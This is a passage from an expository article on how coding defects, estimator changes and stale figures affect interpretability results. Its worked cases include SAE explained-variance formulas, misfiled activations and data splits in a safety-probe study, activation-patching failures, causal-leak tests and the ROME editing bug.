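# Errors, Estimator Changes and Out-of-Date Results in AI Interpretability Research

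## What a reported interpretability result depends on

Interpretability research studies what information a neural network carries at each stage of its computation and which parts of the network cause a given answer. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, tries to reconstruct the computation step by step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey that branch in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer.

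Answers to that question depend on reported figures, meaning any number, table or plot that a paper, post or report presents as a result. A reported figure comes out of a pipeline, the chain of steps from a model and a dataset to the printed value. Most of those steps are ordinary programming, and people make mistakes in them. When someone finds a mistake or a better way to compute the same thing, some of the earlier figures still hold and some don't, and readers often can't tell which.

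### From a prompt to a printed number

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, is a standard test subject in the field. Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of it make it continue "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". She writes a template, generates 300 such sentences with different names, and pairs each with a corrupted version in which the other name is correct ("Anna handed the keys to"). She also picks a metric. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the raw score the model assigns to the right name minus the score it assigns to the wrong one.

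Then she runs the model. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of 768 numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its 12 layers. At 15 tokens per sentence, 300 sentences give about 41 million activations. She saves them to disk so she doesn't have to run the model again for later analyses.

Small choices at this stage can have very large effects. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variation in a middle layer's activations lies along a single direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 97% with every token position included and 3% without the first position. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the same exclusion left the share almost unchanged at 99.7%. Few readers would think to ask whether the first token was included, since that kind of setting sits in a configuration file.

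What the researcher does next depends on her question. To test whether the activations carry some piece of information, she can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation vector $h$ and returns a score

$$s = w^\top h + b,$$

where she fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to labelled examples. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, fitted probes of this form to two models that process both images and text. The probes could pick out unsafe combinations of picture and request, but Zhang and colleagues declined to treat that as evidence of how the models combine the two. A good probe shows that the information is there. The model may never use it.

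If she doesn't know in advance what to look for, she can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features out of a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat h$, and training minimises the average of

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

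The squared error term keeps the reconstruction close to the original, the penalty on the feature strengths drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features. To label a feature, researchers often have a language model write a description based on passages where the feature is active. The autointerpretability score measures how well that description predicts when the feature is active.

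To find out whether a component matters to the answer, she has to intervene on it. In activation patching she runs the model on the original sentence, replaces the activation of a component $S$ with the one from the corrupted twin, written $\tilde h_S$, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. With $M$ for the metric and $f$ for the model, Barez and colleagues write the effect as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big).$$

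If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the effect is 2. Doing this for every connection between components takes a separate run for each one, which is slow. Attribution patching is a fast approximation that uses gradients, the same sensitivities that training relies on:

$$s \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h} \cdot \left(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupt}}\right).$$

It needs two forward runs and one backward pass to score every connection on a given pair of sentences.

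Each pair of sentences now has its own set of scores. She averages the scores over the 300 pairs, keeps the connections whose average exceeds some threshold, and presents what remains as the circuit for this task, meaning the subset of components and connections that carries out the behaviour. Then she makes the plot and copies the headline number into the text. Errors can occur even at this stage. An earlier version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues gave a speed-up of 417 times, calculated from rounded timings, but the unrounded timings give 409.

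### Estimand, estimator, estimate

Statisticians distinguish between an estimand, an estimator and an estimate. The estimand is the quantity a study is meant to measure, such as the causal effect of one component on an answer. The estimator is the procedure that approximates that quantity from data, and the estimate is the resulting number.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, apply this vocabulary to circuits. Their estimand for a component $e$ is its average effect over the whole population of inputs $x$ and corrupted inputs $x_{\text{corr}}$ that represent the behaviour,

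$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}\left[S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}})\right].$$

The researcher takes the mean over a finite sample, because nobody can run every possible sentence about Anna, Tom and a set of keys, and then applies a selection rule to the list of means to get a circuit. The circuit therefore depends on the sample, the scoring method and the selection rule as well as on the model.

An estimator can be inaccurate even when the code is correct. Let the metric be $M = h^2$, with $h = 3$ on the original sentence and $h = 1$ on the corrupted one. Activation patching gives the exact effect, $9 - 1 = 8$. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient at $h = 3$, which is 6, by the difference of 2, and gives 12. The error arises because attribution patching uses a linear approximation, which is poor for this curve over that distance.

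Sign conventions also vary. Barez and colleagues subtract the patched run from the clean run, and Méloux and colleagues do the reverse, so the same experiment gives +2 under one convention and −2 under the other. Either convention is fine, but a script that mixes them will get some signs wrong.

Researchers can also estimate the wrong quantity accurately, a problem that fixing code won't solve. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error from a mismatch between the estimand and the claim, for instance when researchers show that a probe can recover a concept and then report that the network computes it.

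### Why a second run can give a different number

A colleague who repeats an analysis a year later can get a different value for several reasons. The original code may have had a defect, a mistake that made it compute something other than what its authors intended, that has since been fixed. The authors may instead have made an estimator revision, deliberately replacing a correctly implemented estimator with a better one, such as activation patching in place of attribution patching. If nobody changed anything on purpose, the difference may be random or numerical variation.

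A result can also depend on the sample of prompts, the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, and the hardware. When Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features in one SAE had no close match in another. Zhang and colleagues ran one model across several devices and compared its activations with those from a single-device run. The relative difference averaged about 0.5% and was 2.6% at most.

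If two results differ because of a defect in the original work, the old number did not measure what the paper claimed. If they differ because the estimator was revised, the old number is still a correct output of the old procedure, and is misleading only when someone presents it as comparable to new numbers. If they differ because of random variation, neither run is wrong. But random variation can also hide a defect, because people are unlikely to investigate a two-point difference when sound runs routinely differ by three.

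A stale result is a reported figure that predates a relevant fix or revision and that nobody has yet checked against it. It may still be exactly right. If someone recomputes the figure and confirms the value, it is no longer stale. If a new value replaces it, or the authors withdraw the claim, it becomes a superseded result. To identify stale results, people need a provenance record, which is a stored note of the code, data, model, settings and environment that produced each figure.

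### A worked example: how much variance does an SAE explain?

One of the most common reported figures for an SAE is the share of variance it explains, that is, how much of the variation in the activations its reconstructions capture. Barez and colleagues and Delisle and Tan both divide the average squared error by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean $\bar h$. The explained share is one minus that ratio:

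$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2}.$$

The mean is easy to forget. Without it the denominator becomes $\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|_2^2$, and the code runs just as smoothly.

If activations have a single dimension, a mean of 10 and a variance of 1, the average squared activation is $10^2 + 1 = 101$. For an SAE with a mean squared error of 0.5, the uncentred formula gives $1 - 0.5/101$, or about 0.995, and the centred one gives $1 - 0.5/1 = 0.5$. Neither produces an error message. A program that ignored its input and always printed 10 would have a mean squared error of 1 and still score 0.990 on the uncentred formula, so a score of 0.995 does not show that the SAE's reconstruction is nearly perfect.

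Other definitions are in use. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the errors in the numerator, so a constant offset in the reconstruction doesn't affect the result. Suppose the reconstructions from the SAE above are 0.5 too low on average, and their errors have variance 0.25. The mean squared error is still $0.5^2 + 0.25 = 0.5$, but this formula gives 0.75.

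| Formula | The SAE | A program that always prints 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No mean subtracted | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Mean subtracted from the activations | 0.5 | 0 |
| Means subtracted from activations and errors | 0.75 | 0 |

A change from 0.995 to 0.5 may be a defect repair or an estimator revision, depending on what the authors meant to compute. It is a repair if the paper gives the centred formula but the code does not subtract the mean, and a revision if the authors knowingly chose the uncentred formula and later changed their minds. In both cases, every explained-variance figure from before the change is out of date, including those that barely move. With a mean of 0.1 instead of 10, for example, the uncentred formula gives 0.505 and the centred one gives 0.5, which would not change any conclusion.

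A sentence in the methods section can save readers from having to work out whether a large activation mean inflated the explained variance. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an explained variance of 0.9978 and states that the researchers centred all activations with the training mean, which rules out that explanation.

Even the centred formula can greatly understate reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan used it on their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B and found 99.96% of the variance explained, yet the same SAEs left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. That direction holds about 99.9% of all the variance and is easy to reconstruct, so it largely determines the score. If $w_1$ is its share of the variance, the usual score understates the error on the rest by a factor of roughly $1/(1 - w_1)$, which was about 890 for this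 model. The code was correct, so a laboratory that adopted the stricter measure would be making an estimator revision, and its older figures for such models would become out of date.

### Why mistakes go unnoticed

Programmers usually catch errors by comparing the output with a known answer, but interpretability researchers rarely have one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the absence of accepted metrics for evaluating the methods among the field's main problems, and existing metrics can mislead. A standard test for a circuit replaces the signals outside it and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that this test can rank a circuit above another of the same size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. To provide a known answer, the benchmark *Pando* (2026) uses models whose behaviour follows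 a known decision tree, so that researchers can check their predictions against it, but nobody has such a tree for GPT-2.

When people have no better check, they judge a result by whether it looks sensible, which is weak evidence that it is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 film-review sentences through the language model BERT with random weights, so the model had learned nothing. A simple probe on the activations still predicted the sentiment of the reviews with nontrivial accuracy. The title refers to a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses in a dead salmon shown photographs of people. A broken script can also produce a result that looks sensible.

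An error made before activations are saved carries over into every analysis that loads them. Rerunning only the later steps reproduces the same wrong value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reusing saved activations to calculate error bars with little compute, but resampling them can put tight error bars around that wrong value.

A result also depends on indexing, which matches each row of activations to its sentence, layer and label. Every row has the same length, so using the wrong one doesn't raise an error. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time, half the labels are positive, and an indexing error pairs 20% of the test rows with labels from random other rows. The measured accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.86$, which would not look suspicious. If the error scrambles every row, the accuracy drops to 50%, and a paper could wrongly report that the model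 does not represent the concept. Zhang and colleagues' own code at one point stored activations under the wrong sample identifiers. They also list four further errors that an implementer could make in another part of their pipeline, and warn that each would "produce a plausible number".

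## Errors that authors found in their own analyses

Zhang and colleagues found several mistakes in their own project, including the misfiled activations. In the supplement to their paper, they explain what the code did, how they noticed the mistakes, and which conclusions they dropped.

Zhang and colleagues studied requests whose safety depends on a picture. For example, asking how to serve the dish in a photograph is harmless if the food is fresh and unsafe if it has spoiled. They compared two ways of catching the unsafe requests. The cached probe uses activations that the model computes anyway while it reads the request. The safety pass runs the model again with a safety instruction added, and fits a probe to the activations from that second run. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the larger of their two models, the cached probe adds 0.234 milliseconds per request and an independent safety pass adds 95.82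 milliseconds. If the cached probe also caught more unsafe requests, the safety pass would be unnecessary. At one stage the project's tables supported the claim that the cached probe did better on every benchmark.

### A list with two entries per row

Zhang and colleagues split each benchmark into 60% for training, 20% for calibration (choosing the score above which a probe flags a request) and 20% for testing. Each row of data had one harmless and one harmful sample. The code stored the split assignments in two lists, one with an entry per row and one with an entry per sample. Several scripts mistakenly matched the rows, item by item, with the longer per-sample list.

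Nothing crashed, because the function that pairs up two lists simply stops at the end of the shorter one. Suppose there are four rows, whose correct splits are training, test, training and calibration. The longer list then reads training, training, test, test, training, training, calibration, calibration, and the scripts use its first four entries:

| Row | Correct split | Split the scripts used |
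|---|---|---|
| 0 | training | training |
| 1 | test | training |
| 2 | training | test |
| 3 | calibration | test |

The mismatch grows down the list, so row 100 gets the split of row 50. According to the supplement, row $i$ instead got entries $2i$ and $2i+1$, but those are the right entries for that row, so this account can't be quite accurate. Some rows still get the correct split by chance. With a 60/20/20 division and independent splits across rows, the probability is $0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.44$.

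Zhang and colleagues required two independently written programs to compute every key quantity and get matching results. When they wrote the second program for the split assignment, its results differed from the first's, and they traced the difference to the mismatched lists. Looking at the results would probably not have exposed this error.

The researchers describe the numerical effect as modest, but the corrected tables reversed the paper's central conclusion that the cached probe beat the safety pass everywhere. They could see the reversal because they had kept the old tables. In the corrected comparison, the cached probe still catches more unsafe requests in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, but on Qwen3-VL-8B with VSCBench it catches 51.6% and the safety pass catches 60.2%.

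The corrected numbers still came from data split by the text of the request. The benchmark MSSBench uses the same photographs with several requests, so 58.5% of its records reused a training image across splits. Each photograph always has the same label, so a probe could find the right label by recognising the photograph, without assessing any danger. Even a lookup by file size in bytes recovered the held-out labels with perfect accuracy. The results changed again when Zhang and colleagues split the data by image. The table gives the percentage of unsafe requests caught, with the cached probe first and the safety pass second.

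| Model and benchmark | Split by request | Split by image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VSCBench | 51.6 / 60.2 | 41.3 / 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MSSBench | 88.0 / 76.1 | 29.9 / 55.8 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, VSCBench | 34.4 / 15.1 | 34.9 / 10.1 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B, MSSBench | 88.9 / 35.0 | 40.3 / 26.0 |

The cached probe now loses on both benchmarks with the larger model and wins on both with the smaller one. The false-alarm rates in these comparisons range from 2.2% to 9.4%, against a target of 5%, so the narrower gaps call for some caution.

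The request-based split worked as intended, so the switch to image-based splits was an estimator revision. The switch cut one headline figure from 88.0% to 29.9%, while repairing the defect had only a modest effect, so a search for bugs alone would have missed the larger problem.

### Activations filed under the wrong sample

Zhang and colleagues found the misfiling through a test with a known answer. In the standard prompts, the image comes before the request, and each token in these models can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the image tokens cannot depend on the request. But when the team extracted those activations for the same samples with two programs, the values differed by up to 370. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction, stayed above 0.99.

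One of the programs had scrambled its output. It processed the samples in chunks and appended each activation to a long list, ordered by chunk, then by layer within each chunk, then by sample within each layer. It then split the list as if it were ordered by layer and then by sample.

Take two chunks of two samples each, A and B in one and C and D in the other, and two layers. Write A1 for the activation of sample A at layer 1. The program builds the list

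A1, B1, A2, B2, C1, D1, C2, D2

and cuts it in half, treating the first four entries as layer 1 and the last four as layer 2:

| | Place for A | Place for B | Place for C | Place for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | A1 | B1 | **A2** | **B2** |
| Layer 2 | **C1** | **D1** | C2 | D2 |

The entries in bold are wrong. Anyone who looks up sample C at layer 1 gets sample A at layer 2.

In this small example, half the entries are still in the right place. The supplement says that only the first chunk at the first layer is stored correctly, but the table shows that the last chunk at the last layer is too. The share is much smaller in longer runs. For example, with 100 equal chunks and four layers, only 4 of the 400 blocks of activations are in the right place.

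Activations from different samples and layers can have a high cosine similarity when all the vectors share one very large component. For example, the vectors (3000, 0) and (3000, 370) have a cosine similarity of 0.992. Delisle and Tan's measurements of dominant directions suggest that this is common in language models, so a similarity of 0.99 is weak evidence that two activations belong to the same sample.

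Zhang and colleagues considered several wrong explanations before they found the right one. They suspected the request text, but replacing the request with a placeholder or another request changed the activations by only 0.0038 at most. They also suspected that the other samples in a batch affected the result, but the activations were identical to the last bit when they extracted the same 64 samples in four ways: alone, with their neighbours in the file, with others from the same request group, and with a shuffled partner.

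They also considered an indexing error. The row with the same index was the closest match in the other file for at most 1% of samples. In the supplement, they treat this as evidence against an indexing error, reasoning that reordering the rows would have left the matching index closest. That inference looks backwards, because shuffling a file's rows stops rows with the same index from matching, which is what they saw.

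They traced the cause by first running both programs in one process. The inputs and activations were identical, so the fault had to be in how one of the programs saved the activations. They then searched the saved file for a single known activation and found it under the wrong sample and layer.

Zhang and colleagues fixed the error by arranging each chunk by layer and sample before joining the chunks. After this fix, the two programs agreed exactly for SmolVLM2. For Qwen3-VL, the typical largest difference per sample ranged from 0.002 at the shallowest layer they examined to 0.83 at the deepest, compared with about 300 before the fix. They attribute the remaining differences to bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two to three significant digits. At the deepest layer, the difference is about 15% of the standard deviation of the activations.

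Scrambled data had already reached the project's tables, so the researchers recomputed the affected results and added a check that runs before any analysis. When the image comes before the request, two samples with the same photograph must have identical image-token activations. If they don't, the pipeline stops. To confirm that the check could detect scrambling, the researchers ran it on deliberately scrambled copies of all 12 files, and it rejected every copy. One early version of the check had flagged correct files as corrupt because it applied the image-first rule to files in which the request came first. Another used a threshold so loose that a scrambled file would have passed.

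### An apparent difference between two architectures

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with the activations in the right places. Removing the request should leave the image-token activations unchanged. It did for SmolVLM2, but for Qwen3-VL the activations changed by 0.0175 at the first layer and 4.98 at the last. The scrambling had hidden this discrepancy because it produced a much larger one, of 370.

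The order of the tokens prevents both models from passing information from the request back to the image, so this result could not mean that Qwen3-VL does so and SmolVLM2 does not. The remaining suspected cause was length, because the placeholder was shorter than the request it replaced.

Prompt length can affect activations because computers round after adding, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a program rounds every partial sum to bf16, which can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. Then 256 plus 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. If the program adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 plus 2, which is 258. A prompt of a different length changes the shape of the arrays, so the hardware adds the terms in a different order, and every activation can shift a little, including those for tokens before the change.

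To test the effect of prompt length, Zhang and colleagues padded the placeholder with neutral filler. The padded prompt was as long as the real request but carried no information about it. At the deepest layer, it moved the activations by 2.60, compared with 2.06 for the original removal. They also compared existing samples that shared a photograph but had requests of different lengths. On MSSBench, the activations for these samples differed by up to 3.49, so a difference in length was enough to produce most of the 4.98.

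When the researchers padded all three versions of each prompt (the real request, the placeholder and the swapped request) to a common length, the discrepancy fell to exactly zero in both models. This was the best evidence that unequal lengths had caused it. The program now will not run if the lengths differ. None of the paper's reported results changed, because the length effect was roughly the same across the conditions those results compare. However, a reader who saw only the intermediate numbers could have inferred an architectural difference that did not exist.

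### Values that could not be right

Zhang and colleagues caught several smaller mistakes because two numbers contradicted each other or a value was impossible. In one table, the caption said that the "request" column must be at chance because the two members of each pair had the same request, but the column showed 0.83 to 0.96, where chance is 0.5. They read the extraction code and found that the values were correct but the caption was wrong, because the column held the activation at the last token of the whole prompt, which also depends on the image.

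Another analysis was meant to adjust a probe's scores for differences between benchmarks. Two of the adjustments gave the same results as no adjustment, to four decimal places. The code had rescaled both the scores and the threshold by the same benchmark's statistics, so the same scores exceeded the threshold as before. An earlier program for combining the two screening methods calculated the second method's catch rate without using that method's predictions, and its formula could return a negative percentage.

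Other mistakes produced plausible values. A claimed speed-up of 543 times came from dividing timings taken at different batch sizes (the number of requests processed at once). With matched batch sizes, the speed-up is 409 times. A reported gap of 0.23 to 0.49 between a probe's performance on its own benchmark and on a new one was also withdrawn, because the two scores used different metrics.

### Patching code that failed silently

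Impossible values also gave away a fault in an activation-patching experiment. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, gives a language model a question followed by either the correct answer or an incorrect one, each a single token, and compares the activations in the two runs. To find out whether any one layer is responsible for the difference, Marín replaces the activation entering layer $\ell$ in the incorrect run with the one from the correct run, and measures how much of the correct answer's score returns:

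$$e(\ell) = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{patched}} - \text{logit}_{\text{incorrect run}}}{\text{logit}_{\text{correct run}} - \text{logit}_{\text{incorrect run}}}.$$

All three terms are scores for the correct token. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means full recovery.

Early versions of the code could fail without an error message. To read or replace activations, researchers attach small functions called hooks to a model's layers. According to Marín, recent versions of the widely used Transformers library attach their own hooks when a user asks for all the hidden activations. With both sets on the same layers, each triggered the other. Sometimes this produced an endless loop, which Python stops with an error. At other times the program kept running and returned NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results such as 0/0. NaN can go unnoticed because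 many averaging functions can skip it, and a script that uses one will still print an average of the remaining values. The repaired code turns off the library's own collection, attaches one hook at a time, and removes it even if the run fails.

Another error affected only StableLM-2 1.6B, where the average recovery was 1.13 for patches in the middle layers, 1.01 for late ones and 1.38 for one category of question. Marín considered values above 1 impossible, and did not believe that a patch at the first layer could restore the answer. The code had numbered the layers correctly for the Llama and Mistral models, but StableLM-2 stores its layers in a different structure. As a result, the code took activations from the wrong depth, and each patch injected something close to the model's final state. Marín excluded StableLM-2 from the causal conclusion and released corrected code, but has not rerun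 the model with it. The conclusion that no single layer accounts for the effect is now based on LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B.

Those two models may need another look as well. As the paper describes the experiment, the two runs differ only in their last token. Each position draws only on itself and earlier ones, so activations before the last token are the same in both runs at every layer. Replacing the whole activation at the last position should therefore make the rest of the incorrect run identical to the correct one, and recovery should be 1 at any layer, including the first. By this argument, the odd results are the ones the paper kept. LLaMA-2 13B shows an average recovery near 0 with a standard deviation of almost 1. Perhaps the code patches something narrower than the text describes, or some answers are longer than one token. Until someone checks, the finding that no single layer matters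 is weak evidence about how these models work.

Marín also revised a conclusion about Qwen2 1.5B. The study uses a ratio to measure how strongly a model prefers the correct token to the incorrect one at each layer, with 0.5 meaning no preference. Qwen2 scored 0.50 at every layer. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered four models, Marín called this evidence of "a genuine absence" of the mechanism and proposed that models below a certain size do not develop it. In the later version, which covers seven, Marín says the result is plausibly an artefact. Qwen2's tokenizer breaks some of the answers into several pieces, so the code was reading the activation at a fragment of the answer. If the correct and incorrect answers begin with the same fragment, their scores are identical and the ratio is 0.5 whatever the model has learned. The later version also includes Llama 3.2 1B, which is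 smaller than Qwen2 but shows the effect, and Marín now leaves open whether there is a minimum size.

### Clean results from models that were not responding

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) found three leaks in their own language models that let information from later tokens reach earlier positions. This led them to write *The Mask Is Not the Model*, which tests whether a model's code allows such leaks. In one of the three, two alignment steps, each correct on its own, shifted the output twice and exposed one future token. Such leaks are hard to notice during training because access to the next word helps a model predict it, which improves the model's scores.

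The test runs a model on two texts that differ only in the last token and compares the activations at all earlier positions. If the code is correct, the differences are exactly zero. To confirm that the test works, Kim and colleagues inserted 24 artificial leaks into each of eight public models, one at a time, and traced all 192 to the right layer.

Three more models, from the Falcon-H1 family, showed differences of zero at every layer and would have been reported as free of leaks. But the test found none of the 24 artificial leaks in any of them. Kim and colleagues then compared the models' outputs for the two texts and found that the outputs were identical even at the last position, where the texts differed. As loaded on their machines, the models produced outputs that did not depend on the input, although the output scores looked normal. Some optional software for running these models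 was missing, which may have been the cause, but Kim and colleagues did not establish this and make no claim about the models themselves. They now accept a clean result only if the same loaded copy of the model also passes the test with artificial leaks.

That safeguard did not catch everything, because all the tests had used texts of 48 tokens, a length that Kim and colleagues had inherited and never justified. Some of the models they wanted to test process text in chunks of 128 or 256 tokens. A text of 48 tokens fits into one chunk, so it does not test the code that passes information between chunks. When they used longer texts, they found leaks in two released models, caused by code in a shared library. The earlier finding of no leaks in the original eight models was correct for texts of 48 tokens but did not cover longer ones.

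They repeated the test on several of those eight at greater lengths and found no leaks. The paper says that two of them, Gemma-3-1B and RecurrentGemma-2B, ran at three times their window width, the number of tokens that their local attention layers can look back over. The paper's table shows that Gemma did (1,536 tokens for a window of 512), but RecurrentGemma ran at one and a half times its width (3,072 for 2,048). Both lengths exceed the models' windows, so the error does not affect the result.

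Limited numerical precision is another reason a measured difference of zero may not rule out a leak. Kim and colleagues inserted progressively weaker leaks into one small model. At their usual threshold, they appeared to locate weaker leaks with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit numbers, the reverse of what one would expect. They attribute part of this to rounding noise in the 32-bit values. For leaks of relative strength $10^{-11}$ and below, the 32-bit difference at the affected layer was exactly zero even though the leak was present. With 64-bit numbers, they could still measure a difference at $10^{-15}$.

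### Why these cases do not give an error rate

It is tempting to conclude from such accounts that errors are common in interpretability research, or at least more common than most readers assume. They may be, but a collection of disclosed errors can't settle it. For a case to become public, the authors must make a mistake, find it and decide to write about it. If $p$ is the share of papers with an error, $d$ the chance that the authors find it and $r$ the chance that they disclose it, the share of papers that report an error is

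$$p \times d \times r.$$

Suppose that 1% of papers report an error that their authors found in their own analysis. If authors find half of their errors and disclose a fifth of those, then 10% of papers contained an error. If they find a fifth of their errors and disclose a tenth of those, then 50% did. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates at which authors find and disclose their errors.

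Whether readers learn of such errors depends heavily on the authors. Zhang and colleagues corrected all their errors before submitting the paper, so they could have published the final tables without mentioning them. Their list of mistakes is long partly because they searched thoroughly, using duplicate programs and checks that could fail. A paper that discloses no errors may come from a more careful group or from one that didn't check for them.

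The kinds of error disclosed are unlikely to be representative either. An author will probably investigate a recovery of 1.38, but not one of 0.4 if 0.4 was expected. Errors that support the expected result should therefore be rarer among disclosed errors than among all errors. Estimating how common errors are would require choosing papers without regard to what their authors have disclosed, then checking the code and data behind each one.

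## Errors in shared code, released data and training recipes

Kim and colleagues traced the leaks in two released models to a shared library. Anyone else who ran those models with the same code had the leaks too. Interpretability researchers reuse each other's code, download each other's activations and copy each other's training settings, so one defect can end up in many papers whose authors made no mistake. The effect on each paper depends on which step the defect changed and whether the paper's figures use that step.

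### Edits that broke the model

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 for changing a single fact in a language model, such as who the US president is. Other researchers have used it to study how models store facts and to remove information from them. In early 2024, several groups reported that a single ROME edit could make a model repeat one word endlessly, fail at ordinary tasks, lose earlier edits and become impossible to edit further. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced these "disabling edits" to the code, though they had looked like a limitation of the method.

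ROME treats one of the model's weight matrices, $W$, as a lookup table. A key vector $k$ represents the subject of the fact, and $Wk$ is the value that the model looks up for it. To insert a new fact, ROME finds a value $v_*$ that leads the model to the new answer, then adds a correction to $W$:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys of other facts, so that the edit disturbs those facts as little as possible. Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k$ gives $v_* - Wk$, so the edited matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for this key.

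To make the edit work in different contexts, ROME puts several random prefixes in front of the prompt and averages the resulting keys. According to the paper, this average, $\bar k$, is the key throughout the equation. The released code also used the key of the bare prompt, $k^o$, in two places:

$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk^o)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{\bar k^\top C^{-1} k^o}.$$

With a single key, the denominator is a kind of squared length and is always positive, but with two different keys it can be almost zero, which makes the correction very large. Suppose $C$ is the identity matrix, $\bar k = (2, 0)$ and $k^o = (0.01, 2)$. The intended denominator is 4, but the code divides by 0.02, so the result is 200 times larger.

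Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same inconsistency and measured its effect in three models. The table shows the average size of the denominator, followed by the models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. The perplexities after editing are the highest the team found for the disabling edits.

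| | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator, normal edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Denominator, disabling edits | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity before editing | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
| Perplexity after editing, released code | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
| Perplexity after editing, averaged keys only | 70.7 | 51.8 | 33.2 |

Most edits worked despite the faulty code, which helps explain why the defect went unnoticed for two years. In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, almost all the edits that disabled the model had a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. These models have unusual activations at the first position. A prefix moves the subject away from that position, so $\bar k$ and $k^o$ point in very different directions for these prompts. Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b add a marker before every text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed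 the marker, these models collapsed as well. Even with the marker, Llama2-7b collapsed on 21 of 21,919 test facts. The subjects of those facts all ended in a full stop, but Yang and colleagues did not work out why that matters.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the repair changes ROME's published performance. They made 5,000 edits with each version of the code and combined three percentages into one score: how often the edit worked, how often it carried over to paraphrases, and how often it left unrelated facts unchanged.

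| Test | Released code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate edits, GPT-J | 89.3 | 92.2 |
| Separate edits, GPT-2-XL | 89.4 | 89.2 |
| 5,000 edits in a row, GPT-J | 57.5 | 80.2 |

The conclusions of a paper that averaged over separate edits would therefore probably be the same with the corrected code. The conclusions of a paper that made many edits to the same model would probably change, because one disabling edit damages the model for every later edit. Results from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose which layer to edit, should be unaffected because that step comes before the faulty equation.

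Correcting the code did not solve all of ROME's problems. With the corrected code, GPT-J scores 80.6 for leaving unrelated facts unchanged when edits are made separately, but 59.5 after 5,000 edits in a row. Gupta and colleagues regard this gradual decline as a limitation of the method. Yang and colleagues found that edits that destroyed the model under the original code now mostly fail. The new fact took hold in 5% of these edits on GPT-2-XL, 31% on GPT-J and 19% on Llama2-7b, compared with over 90% of normal edits. The corrected code stores the new fact under $\bar k$, but the test prompt has no prefix and so produces $k^o$. When Yang and colleagues added a random prefix to the test prompt, the rates rose to 100%, 100% and 91%.

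### Neuron explanations from a slightly different GPT-2

The defect in ROME was in code that people ran themselves, whereas OpenAI's neuron explanations were results that people downloaded. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what each neuron in GPT-2 XL responds to, and to make the predictions behind each explanation's autointerpretability score. OpenAI released the activations, explanations and scores in May 2023, and added a set for GPT-2 small in July.

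On 30 August 2023, OpenAI disclosed a bug on the repository page of its automated interpretability project. The team had run the GPT-2 models with an optimised implementation of GELU instead of GPT-2's own. Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, a copy of that page from September 2024, includes the notice.

GELU is the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation. It multiplies the input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than $x$. For large positive inputs the result is close to $x$, for large negative ones it is close to zero, and in between it dips to about −0.17. Programmers often use an approximation because $\Phi$ is slow to compute. GPT-2's original code uses

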